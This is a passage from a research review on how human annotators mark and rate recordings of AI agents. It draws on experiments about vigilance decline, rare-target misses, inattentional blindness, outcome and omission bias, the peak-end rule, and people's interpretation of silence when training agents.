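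The reply holds if raters are more likely to mark more important events, across all the kinds of event an agent can choose between, if none of those events is so bad or so valuable that raters almost always mark it, and if raters' habits don't change as the agent improves. Building a tower may come close to meeting these conditions, but moving a cup through a room with a vase in it does not.

### What silence can mean

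The IBT loss with a positive C treats every unmarked moment as one where nothing changed, whether the moment was neutral, the annotator missed it, or the annotator didn't think it was worth a click.

The probability that a rater marks the detour is 0.15 whether raters notice it 30% of the time and mark it in half of those cases, or notice it 50% of the time and mark it in 30% of those cases. The marks alone don't distinguish these two situations, which need different remedies. Raters who miss the detour need to watch more slowly or have it pointed out, while raters who see it and don't bother to click need different instructions. The marks also don't show whether the 85% who left the detour unmarked thought it was worthless.

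Bekker and Davis describe the same difficulty in medical records, where a missing diagnosis may mean that a patient is healthy or that nobody has examined them. They explain that learning from such data requires assumptions about how people choose what to label, how the positive and negative examples are distributed, or both. Later researchers have tried to correct for those choices by estimating each item's propensity, its probability of receiving feedback.

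People who train an agent live differ in what they mean by silence. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) classified the strategies of 227 people who trained a simulated agent with rewards and punishments. Of these, 125 usually rewarded correct actions and did not respond to wrong ones, and 93 usually responded to both. Only 6 mainly punished wrong actions and did not respond to correct ones, and 3 rarely responded at all.

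The meaning of silence depends on the teacher's strategy. Suppose an action is equally likely to be right or wrong. If a teacher stays silent after 10% of right actions and 90% of wrong ones, a silence means there is a 0.9 probability that the action was wrong. If those rates are reversed, there is a 0.9 probability that it was right, and if the rates are equal, silence carries no information. Loftin and colleagues built an algorithm that infers the teacher's strategy from cases where the right action is already known, and compared it with one that assumes a fixed strategy. The learner mastered the whole task in 50% of sessions with the first and 23% with the second.

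This method works because the same action comes up repeatedly and is either right or wrong. In a Playhouse episode, most unmarked moments are probably neither right nor wrong, and the average episode had only 1.2 raters, so there is little data for inferring each rater's habits.

Developers can also choose how to interpret silence and see how well the agent learns. In *Policy Shaping with Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) asked 26 volunteers to judge moves in the video game Pac-Man. The volunteers gave no response 30% of the time. The researchers trained agents on the same responses under different interpretations of silence, and the agents learned best when silence counted as approval. But the recorded moves were already better than random, and labelling every move as good also worked better than labelling every move as bad. The result may therefore reflect the quality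 of the recorded moves more than what the volunteers meant by silence.

Another solution is to have annotators mark when nothing is happening. Nie and colleagues' annotators mark stretches in which a robot's progress stalls, as well as setbacks and recoveries. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses a model to divide robot recordings into segments of progress, idling, failure and recovery. In the red cup example, either scheme would give the two idle minutes their own label.

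Even then, researchers have to decide what unmarked time means. When a successful recording contains no marked events, Nie and colleagues assume that progress rises steadily from start to finish, so each unmarked second counts as a small gain, whereas the Playhouse loss treats it as no change. Nie and colleagues have better grounds for their assumption, because people inspected the whole collection and annotated every recording that the researchers kept, independently of a first pass by an AI model. On one set of 8,146 recordings, the people and the model chose the same main category 88% of the time. That agreement makes it less likely that a stall went unmarked because nobody was looking, but the people and the model could still have overlooked the same events.

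## Laboratory evidence on what observers notice and whom they blame

The Playhouse team did not measure how many important events raters missed. Laboratory experimenters can count misses because they plant the events themselves. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1940s, mostly with radar operators, baggage screeners and radiologists in mind. The experiments below did not use recordings of AI agents, so applying their results to event marks requires some inference.

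### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more submarines the longer they watched their screens, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, reported in 1948, observers watched a moving pointer on a simulated display for two hours and reported its occasional double steps. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more slowly after that. In later studies the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

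Observers might report fewer signals because they no longer perceive them or because they have become more reluctant to report what they see. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such experiments, distinguishes sensitivity (the ability to tell signals from background) from the criterion (the amount of evidence a person wants before reporting a signal). These correspond roughly to the two parts of marking probability, noticing an event and deciding to mark it.

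*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of vigilance research. Observers almost always adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal as a watch goes on. Researchers dispute whether observers also lose sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis found a loss in most of 138 experimental conditions, but critics replied that people raise so few false alarms in easy tasks that a stricter criterion can look like lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that this explains some, but not all, of the measured loss.

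Under either explanation, an annotator late in a shift would leave more events unmarked. A stricter criterion would affect doubtful cases first, such as a slightly loose grip or a near miss, while the annotator would still mark a smashed vase. According to the National Academies' chapter, people also detect stronger signals more steadily over time, so the gap between salient and quiet events could widen during a shift. Mackworth found that urging people to pay attention made no difference to the decline, but a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed it.

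### Rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in cluttered displays somewhat like baggage X-rays. When half of the displays contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, people missed 30%. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It also appears in a mobile game in which players inspect simulated luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted items that appeared in more than 1% of cases 92% of the time, but spotted items that appeared in fewer than 0.15% of cases only 27% of the time.

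Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's criterion for reporting a target was 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Lapses of attention may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and traced most misses of rare targets to such lapses.

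The prevalence effect matters for event marks because training makes an agent's mistakes rarer. Suppose raters mark every mistake they notice, but the share they miss rises from 7% to 30% as mistakes become rare. Under the Playhouse loss with C = 1, the penalty for a mistake would fall from 1.36 to 0.45, even though the mistake would be just as bad. Rare accidents would also get weaker penalties than common fumbles from the start.

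This prediction may not hold for annotators. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the shift was considerably larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and annotators seldom get such feedback. Without it, the opposite can happen. When people sort ambiguous items one at a time and one category becomes rarer, they often start to include milder cases in it, an effect known as prevalence-induced concept change. Raters of a much improved agent might therefore begin to mark hesitations they would once have ignored, and the number of negative marks could stay about the same while the marks came to cover milder faults. Researchers have found this widening mainly in tasks where the category is vague, and not reliably in visual search, so it is more likely to affect marks for clumsiness or irrelevance than marks for a broken vase.

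### Unexpected objects

People who concentrate on one task often miss something unexpected in plain view, which is called inattentional blindness. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The final scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

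*Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, found five such studies in radiology, some of which hid a medically important finding, such as a large breast mass, rather than a gorilla. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. They attribute this to skill, because experts learn to filter out what is irrelevant to their task.

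A Playhouse rater checking whether the agent puts an orange duck on a shelf is in a similar position. If the agent blocks a doorway with a chair while doing this, the rater may look straight at the chair and not notice it. The guidelines told raters to watch for things being knocked over, so the risk is greatest for harms they did not list. The 2024 review also notes that radiologists who find one abnormality in an image become less likely to find others. A rater who has just marked a dropped cup may likewise overlook a less conspicuous error a few seconds later.

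### Things that do not happen

People learn from the presence of a cue more easily than from its absence. Psychologists first reported this feature-positive effect in pigeons, and Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980) demonstrated it in adults in *The Feature-Positive Effect in Adult Human Subjects*. Students looked at sets of symbols and tried to work out what made some sets "good". They found the rule much more easily when the presence of a particular symbol made a set good than when its absence did.

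For several kinds of useful behaviour, the only result is that something does not happen. Steering around a vase prevents a collision, restraint leaves a fragile object untouched, and upkeep such as wiping a wet floor prevents slips. The feature-positive effect suggests that annotators will be slow to connect these absences with what the agent did.

The evidence is indirect, because the students had to discover an unknown rule, while annotators already know that broken vases are bad. But annotators still have to think of the collision that did not occur, and nothing on the screen reminds them of it. Developers could give them something to look for by listing "passed a fragile object at a safe distance" as a positive event. This would help only with the kinds of prevention that the developers had foreseen.

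### Judging a decision by its result

An annotator who notices an event can still give it the wrong sign. A common reason is outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision more highly when it turns out well. Outcome bias concerns single decisions, unlike the peak-end rule.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides on a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The students knew the odds and were told to rate the quality of the thinking, so the result should not have affected their ratings. Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

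In the original study, each student saw both versions of a case, and many repeated an answer they remembered, which probably made outcome bias look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. Even the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count gave higher ratings after a success. The replication used only one scenario, but *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* reports the same bias in all four of its parenting dilemmas.

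The average rating in the replication stayed above zero even when the operation failed, so most people still thought the decision was sound. But an event mark has to be positive or negative. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the people who read that the operation failed would have called the physician's decision incorrect, compared with almost none of those who read that it succeeded.

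Outcome bias may do less harm in training a reward model than in judging a surgeon accused of malpractice. Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are informative across a series of similar decisions, because they show how often a choice works. If an agent faces the same choice in a thousand episodes, a sound decision will usually turn out well, so it will earn mostly positive marks.

This averaging fails for rare disasters. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut within a centimetre of the vase and breaks it once in 100 episodes. If raters judge the shortcut by its result, they will give it 99 positive marks for every negative one, however valuable the vase is.

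### Omissions and unusual causes

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by an action more severely than harm caused by a failure to act. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* gives the example of parents who are reluctant to vaccinate their children even though the disease poses a greater risk than the vaccine. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, participants judged twelve kinds of violation, each committed either by an act or by an omission. They rated the omission as less wrong for eleven kinds, and the difference for the twelfth was in the same direction. They also gave lighter sentences for omissions. For euthanasia, the average was 10 months in prison for an omission and 15 for an act.

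These participants were judging moral offences, so the size of the effect may be quite different for household chores, but the direction is still plausible. Raters would probably be quicker to mark an agent that pushes a glass off the table than one that watches a glass roll off and does nothing. An omission also has no obvious moment for the rater to click on. Raters may therefore fail to penalize neglected upkeep for much the same reason that they fail to reward good upkeep.

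People adapt when observers judge omissions leniently. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* found no omission effect in people's own choices about generosity, but it describes an experiment by DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban in which players divided money and could let a selfish default stand. They did this more often when someone else could punish them. An agent trained on marks that rarely penalize inaction has a similar incentive to let harm happen.

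Blame also depends on which of several causes stands out as unusual. A fire needs both oxygen and a lit match, but people say that the match caused it. *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* reports that researchers have replicated this preference in many scenarios. When they varied how rare a necessary event was, people regarded it as more of a cause the rarer it was. *Plural Causes* (2026) describes the two main influences on such judgements as how normal an event is and how the causes combine to produce the result.

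Suppose an agent always carries cups by the rim, which does no harm until a dog runs past and the cup falls. Both the grip and the dog were necessary for the fall, but raters will tend to blame the dog. The bad habit then gets no negative mark in this episode, just as it got none when nothing went wrong. Likewise, if the agent always grips cups firmly, the grip seems ordinary, and a rater is more likely to credit a dramatic catch than the habit that usually makes catches unnecessary. The same preference for unusual causes could mislead people who search an agent's log for the root cause of a failure.

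But a bad outcome does not always increase blame. Aiyer and colleagues' participants held the decision-maker less responsible for failures than for successes (averages of 5.51 and 6.01 on a seven-point scale), although they rated the failed decisions as worse. *The good, the bad, and the timely* similarly found that people were less willing to say that someone had caused an unforeseen effect if the effect was bad. Whether raters mark a failure negatively may therefore depend on whether the guidelines ask them to judge the agent's decision or its responsibility for what happened.

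### What changes when the observer can rewind

Annotators have two advantages over Mackworth's observers. People detect signals more accurately when they are frequent, and the Playhouse raters placed about 170 marks per hour of recording, compared with about 30 signals an hour in the tasks behind the classic vigilance curves in Klein and Feltmate's review. Annotators can also pause the recording, which keeps a signal in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that vigilance experiments use fleeting signals, whereas a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals remain visible, so annotators who pause and look carefully should tire less than radar operators did.

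Fast browsing loses much of this advantage. The National Academies' chapter reports that detection improves with a signal's duration up to about four seconds. If a rater goes through a recording at eight times normal speed, a four-second detour is on the screen for half a second.

Letting people change their previous answer can reduce the prevalence effect. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) had 20 people look for tools among toys, clothes and other objects. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When the share of displays containing a tool fell from 50% to 2%, the miss rate rose from 10% to 31% without the key and from 4% to 10% with it. The smaller rise was not statistically reliable with ten people in the group. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but answered "absent" too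 quickly.

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the rarity of targets explained misses in radiology, where readers take their time, but later evidence from a breast-screening service suggests otherwise. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but only 12% of the same cancers in a session where half of the cases were positive. Being able to look again helps people who suspect a mistake, as Fleck and Mitroff's participants did moments after answering, but a rater who never noticed a near miss has no reason to rewind.

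The prevalence effect also depends on how difficult the search is. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect in a fairly easy search, even among novices. Raters may therefore keep catching dropped cups even when these are rare, but miss more of the subtle errors as those become rarer.

A high average rate of events also gives raters only limited protection against missing rare kinds. Players of the luggage game were sensitive to how often each item appeared, and they missed the rarest items despite finding plenty of others. A rater who marks 14 events in an episode could similarly miss a kind of mistake that occurs once in a thousand episodes.

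Telling annotators what to look for helps them notice the events on the list, but may make them more likely to overlook everything else. Drew's radiologists were looking for lung nodules, and most of them missed an image of a gorilla inserted in the scans. Letting raters rewind a recording doesn't help them notice what didn't happen, such as a collision that was avoided, because the recording doesn't show it. Rewinding probably also increases outcome bias, since a rater who skips to the end and back knows how each decision turned out before marking it. Developers could have raters mark decisions before they see the results, but the raters would then find it harder to tell which actions had mattered.

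Developers could also plant known events in the recordings. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses, and they also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) inserted occasional displays with known targets and gave people feedback afterwards. Misses fell, but mainly for the kinds of target they had planted. Planting near misses would therefore probably help raters notice near misses, but not forms of carelessness that weren't planted. It would still let developers directly measure the marking probability for each kind of event planted.

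## Laboratory evidence on how people judge an experience after it ends

An annotator may notice every important event in an episode and still misjudge the episode as a whole, because they have to reduce everything they saw to one rating. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied how people make such overall judgments, mostly by asking them to rate their own pain or pleasure. They found that a few moments often count for much more than the rest, and that the length of an experience counts for surprisingly little. These findings are less certain to apply to annotators, who judge an agent's actions rather than their own feelings.

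### Sums, averages and the peak-end rule

Suppose someone rates their discomfort at n equally spaced moments, giving the ratings d1, d2, …, dn. Three simple formulas turn these into an overall figure:

Sum = d1 + d2 + … + dn

Average = (d1 + d2 + … + dn) / n

Peak-end = (highest rating + dn) / 2

The sum of discomfort over time grows with every extra minute of discomfort, which fits the principle that adding pain to an experience cannot make it better. The average can break this principle, because an extra minute that is milder than the others lowers it. The peak-end rule uses only the worst moment and the last one. Like the average, it implies duration neglect, in which the length of the experience has little or no effect of its own on the final judgement.

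| Discomfort ratings | Sum | Average | Peak-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 2 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| 2, 2, 2, 8 | 14 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |

The experience 6-6-6-2 is worse than 2-2-2-8 by both the sum and the average. The peak-end rule reverses the ranking because the second experience ends at its worst point.

The last two rows come from a 1992 experiment by Varey and Kahneman. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes how participants read ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as listening to a loud drill. They judged 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it adds five more minutes of discomfort. An average of the ratings can explain this because the final 4 lowers it, but a sum cannot because the final 4 raises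 it.

### Films, cold water and colonoscopies

The first direct test on people's own experiences used short films without a plot. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students pleasant films, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and unpleasant ones, such as an amputation. Each film had a version of about half a minute and one about three times as long, and each student saw only one version of each. As they watched, the students moved a slider to show how they felt. After each film, they marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimetre line.

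The long unpleasant films scored 65 on average and the short ones 55. The long pleasant films scored 53 and the short ones 50, a difference that chance could explain. The long version of a puppy film scored slightly lower than the short one, apparently because students had tired of the puppy by the end.

A 100-millimetre line cannot record a score three times as high as 55, so the small differences prove little by themselves. Better evidence is the correlation between length and overall score after the researchers controlled for each student's most extreme feeling and their feeling in the last ten seconds. It was 0.06 for pleasant films and −0.02 for unpleasant ones. The students had noticed the difference in length, since they estimated that the long versions lasted twice as long as the short ones.

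The experiment is less convincing about the special role of the end. For the unpleasant films, peak and end ratings correlated at 0.91, and the peak alone predicted the overall score slightly better than the two together. Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated the average feeling during each film, but this added no information. They had deliberately chosen films that kept people's feelings fairly steady, so the average could not differ much from the peak or the end.

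The cold-water experiment showed the effect of an ending more clearly. Kahneman and colleagues had 32 male students hold one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed by about one degree. The extra 30 seconds still hurt, but less. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 of 32 students chose the longer one, as did 24 of 37 in a replication.

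The students' reports during the trials fit the peak-end rule. After 60 seconds, their discomfort averaged 8.4 on a scale from 0 to 14 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. In the long trial it then fell to about 5.7. If the 60-second rating was also the worst, averaging the worst and final ratings gives 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the 11 who felt little or no relief.

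Mistaken memories may account for part of the result, because six students thought the longer trial was the shorter one and nine noticed no difference. But the students' beliefs about length correlated only weakly with their choices (0.16). Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people could usually recall how long each trial had lasted but did not use this when choosing.

Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in hospital patients. According to Fredrickson and Kahneman's summary, 101 people rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel) that took between 4 and 69 minutes. Their pain at the worst moment and over the last few minutes together predicted how much pain they remembered, but the length of the procedure did not.

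In a later trial, reported in *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) deliberately changed how the procedure ended. They randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal colonoscopy or one in which the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This reduced pain in the final minutes from 2.5 to 1.7 on a ten-point scale. Patients in the modified group later rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, against 4.9 in the other group, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They were also slightly more likely to return for another colonoscopy (53% against 48%), but this difference was statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for patients' medical histories and findings.

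Because patients did not choose their group, the trial is good evidence that a milder ending causes patients to remember less discomfort. It doesn't show that they judge the experience by combining its peak and its end, since extra minutes of mild discomfort also lower the average. Remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with peak pain (0.44) or pain in the final minutes (0.33). Its correlation with length was only 0.10.

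### Why the peak and the average are hard to separate

In their meta-analysis, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) describe the peak-end effect as large and robust across the conditions they examined, and stronger than the effects of an experience's length, beginning or lowest point. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) report the main figures from that meta-analysis in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*. Across 174 effect sizes, the correlation between the peak-end measure and later judgements was 0.581 (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661), while the effect of duration was close to zero.

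A correlation of 0.581 means the peak and end account for about a third of the variation in people's later judgements. But the meta-analysis also found that the average predicts those judgements about as well. The combined evidence therefore supports duration neglect more strongly than it supports the claim that people use the peak and end instead of an average.

In most experiments, the peak and end of an experience rise and fall with its average. Someone who hates mental arithmetic will probably report high discomfort in every round of it, which raises all three. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018) gave 401 students between five and nine rounds of additions and asked about their discomfort after each round. The discomfort students remembered a few minutes later correlated 0.86 with the average, 0.84 with the peak and 0.76 with the end, but −0.03 with the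 length of the task. Adding the average to the peak and the end improved the researchers' predictions only slightly. With correlations this close, though, whichever measure is entered into the analysis first will appear to explain most of the remembered discomfort that the analysis can predict.

A larger sample alone would not separate the peak-end rule from simple averaging. *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* (Lim, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) cites a result that the two make the same predictions when people differ in their general level of feeling and their feelings persist from one moment to the next. Telling them apart requires sequences such as 6-6-6-2 and 2-2-2-8, for which their predictions differ.

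Lim and colleagues had 66 men rate photographs of women for attractiveness, then watch sequences of four or seven of these photographs and rate their overall satisfaction with each sequence. The average of the individual ratings predicted satisfaction better than the peak-end formula did, although the peak and the end each had some predictive power.

By contrast, a small study of a vocabulary app supports the peak-end rule. Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, had 32 students learn either four or eight words, rate the whole experience, and rate each page of the app while watching a replay of their screen. The overall rating correlated at 0.76 with the mean of the peak and end ratings, but at only 0.31 with the average over all pages. In a second experiment with 56 students, adding colour and cartoon-like characters to the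 completion page or the final page improved the overall rating. As in the colonoscopy trial, improving the final page also raises the average, so only the first experiment, which had few participants, favours the peak-end rule over averaging.

### Experiences that do not fit the rule

One well-known demonstration of the peak-end rule for pleasant events has failed to replicate. Do, Rupert and Wolford (2008) reported that trick-or-treating children were happier with a chocolate bar alone than with a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No peak-end rule for simple positive experiences observed in children and adults*, tested the same idea in three experiments with 988 people. In the largest experiment, participants rated a Mars bar 5.72 out of 7 on average, a lollipop 4.53, and a Mars bar followed by a lollipop 5.76.

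The pair should have scored about 5.1 if people had either combined the peak and the end or taken a simple average, so the result counts against both explanations. People seem instead to have judged the gifts by the better of the two. Across the three experiments, the data were nearly eight times as likely if there was no peak-end effect as if there was one, although the results of the third, which used toys, slightly favoured an effect.

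Mah and Bernstein point out that receiving a gift is short and simple. Their participants rated it immediately, so they didn't need a shortcut to summarise a long experience. Their failure to find a peak-end effect is therefore less relevant to someone rating a five-minute recording, but it does show that people don't apply the peak-end rule to every sequence of good and less good events.

Experiences with more varied content give mixed results. In *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) showed 40 students a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes, in which two scientists cheerfully wake an android and one then kills the other. Immediately afterwards, the most pleasant moment best predicted how pleasant the students had found the film overall, explaining 42% of the variation. About a week later, the average was the best predictor, explaining 46%, compared with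 29% for the peak and end combined. The end alone did not reliably predict overall ratings at either time. However, the students rated the individual scenes only after the film was over, so the ratings meant to capture each moment also came from memory.

The peak-end rule is less accurate at predicting how people judge whole days. Li and colleagues describe a study of three national samples in which the average of people's feelings, weighted by how long each lasted, best predicted how they judged a day. The end of the day hardly counted, and peaks mattered mainly when people made comparisons. In another study they describe, the average also best predicted how happy people remembered being on holidays lasting 2 to 16 days.

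Duration neglect can also occur without the peak-end rule, and vice versa. Li and colleagues cite a study of meals in which length, peak and end all had little effect on people's judgements. Li and Lapate found roughly the reverse in a preregistered experiment with 60 students, who watched sequences of four to seven very short film clips, some pleasant and some unpleasant. The peak and the end had extra influence, mainly because of the unpleasant clips, but the students also took duration into account. The end counted for more in longer sequences, which Li and Lapate interpret as a sign that people have a limited capacity to combine feelings over time.

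### Judging what happened to someone else

Some of the earliest evidence comes from observers judging other people's experiences. In Varey and Kahneman's experiment, participants judged a stranger's discomfort from a list of numbers, and the peak and the end together explained 94% of the variation in their judgements. Adding the length of the experience explained only another 3%. In the colonoscopy study, doctors and nurses who had watched the procedure also rated patients' overall discomfort. Kahneman and colleagues report that these ratings depended mainly on the worst and final moments and were unrelated to the length of the procedure.

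Mah and Bernstein describe an experiment in which people rated a very happy invented life that ended early as more desirable than the same life with five more years that were pleasant but less happy. The participants had not lived these lives, so people can rely on a few moments when judging an experience even if they didn't feel its pain or pleasure themselves.

The difficulty of combining the information seems to matter more. Lim and colleagues summarise one study in which the peak-end bias disappeared when people saw a sequence without distraction, and another in which it appeared when people saw numbers but not when they saw a graph. A developer who wants an overall rating could therefore show annotators a timeline of the episode next to the rating scale, though neither study tested this on recordings of behaviour.

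Another difference is that the nurses judged how bad an experience had been, while an annotator judges how well an agent did its task. Evidence from supervisors or contest judges would be a closer match, because they also compare a performance with a standard. Li and colleagues' own study, in which 324 patients answered questions about consultations with their doctors, comes somewhat closer than the pain experiments. Trust in the doctor correlated at 0.861 with ratings of the end of the visit, 0.839 with ratings of the consultation process and 0.830 with ratings of moments the researchers had chosen as likely peaks. The differences are tiny, and patients gave all the ratings in one sitting, so a generally good impression could have raised every answer.

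Li and colleagues argue that people should appraise events in broadly the same way they judge past pain, by retrieving a few moments, giving salient ones more weight and neglecting duration. The size of the effect may differ, because the classic experiments involved strong and mostly unpleasant feelings. In milder everyday experiences, the average feeling predicts later judgments about as well as the peak and ending do, or better. Watching a simulated agent carry a cup is presumably a mild experience. However, annotators usually give their rating soon after watching, and Li and colleagues cite evidence that peaks and endings have the most influence after such short delays and lose it somewhere between three and seven weeks later.

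When people judge how well an agent performed a task, giving extra weight to the ending can be correct. If somebody asks for a cup on the table, whether the cup ends up there matters more than where it was halfway through. A single terrible moment may also deserve to dominate the judgement, for example if the agent starts a fire while fetching the cup. In the pain studies, researchers could call it a mistake when people preferred a longer trial that contained all the pain of the shorter one. Household tasks have no equally simple standard, because some moments matter more than others.

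A test on annotators would therefore have to change when an event happens without changing its consequences. Researchers could show two groups an episode in which the agent drops a plastic cup and recovers it, in the first minute for one group and in the last minute for the other, with the cup reaching the table at the same time in both. If the second group gave lower ratings, the timing of the drop would be the only explanation. Researchers could also extend a period of idling from one minute to three and see whether the rating fell.

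Researchers would also need to decide what counts as the end. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier study by Fredrickson in which pairs of strangers held three half-hour conversations. Participants who believed they had finished judged the relationship largely by how they had felt during the last conversation, while those who expected to meet again did not. The Playhouse episodes stopped after five minutes, which could be in the middle of an instruction. An annotator might therefore give more weight to the end of the last completed task than to the final seconds of the recording.

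### Rating after the episode and marking during review

The peak-end rule applies most directly when an annotator watches an episode and then gives it a single rating. Suppose the annotator, scoring faults from 0 to 10, would give the dropped cup a 7, each idle minute a 4 and the successful final moment a 0. The peak-end formula averages the 7 and the 0, so the episode gets 3.5 whether the agent wastes two minutes or four. A reward model trained on such ratings would not learn to penalize the extra delay.

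The same could happen when annotators compare two episodes from memory. In the cold-water experiment, 22 students chose the longer trial and 10 chose the shorter one. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices would score the longer trial 0.79 higher, even though it contained more pain. The study of whole days that Li and colleagues describe also suggests that peaks may matter more in comparisons than in separate ratings.

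Telling annotators in advance that they will give a rating may help a little. In a second experiment, Fredrickson and Kahneman had 96 students rank the films by how much each would add to an overall pleasant or unpleasant experience. Half knew about the ranking before they watched, and half learned of it afterwards. For unpleasant films, the correlation between length and ranking was 0.24 in the first group and 0.12 in the second, but this difference was only marginally significant. Drawing attention to time may work better. Li and colleagues cite evidence that duration regains some of its influence when it is salient, so a visible clock or a question about wasted time could make annotators take delays into account.

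An annotator who marks events judges one moment at a time, often with that moment on the screen, and doesn't have to rate the whole episode with a single number. Fredrickson and Kahneman recommend a similar method for research on emotion, in which replaying a recording gives people concrete cues to what happened and when. The two kinds of judgement can differ considerably. In Xie and Li's first experiment, the average of the students' page-by-page ratings during the replay correlated only modestly with their rating of the whole experience.

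Memory can still influence event marks, depending on how annotators review the recording. Annotators who mark events during the first viewing rely on memory very little, but those who watch to the end and then go back for the moments they remember will probably return to the most striking and most recent ones. The Playhouse raters could have worked either way. In the red-cup episode, a rater who went back from memory would be more likely to mark the drop and the setting down than the detour round the vase, even if they had noticed and approved of the detour at the time.

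The same problem arises on a shorter timescale when a single mark has to cover a stretch of behaviour. If the agent searches a room for 40 seconds, the annotator has to judge whether the whole search was good before clicking. They may rely on whether the agent found the cup at the end, or on one obviously foolish moment, such as looking in the same drawer twice.

Event marks also lose information about duration for a reason unrelated to memory: a click records a point in the recording but no length. Under the Playhouse loss, one negative mark lowers utility at about the moment of the click, whether the fault lasted two seconds or two minutes. Even an annotator who remembers exactly how long the agent stood idle can convey this only by clicking repeatedly during the idle period.

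## Studies of people teaching a learning agent

Someone training an agent live watches it act and presses a key for good or bad whenever they want. This is closer to event marking than rating a film or a painful procedure is, because the person chooses which moments to judge. The live-training algorithms of the 2000s and 2010s are now mostly of historical interest, and the agents were simple ones like virtual dogs, Tetris players and robots in small mazes. The human behaviour is still useful evidence, because the experiments recorded when people responded, how much they praised or criticised, and when they did nothing.

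### Late feedback

A person needs a moment to see what an agent did, judge it and press a key, and by then a fast agent is already doing something else. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a method that deals with this delay, called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A TAMER agent learns to predict what feedback a person would give each possible action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer had already considered an action's later effects.

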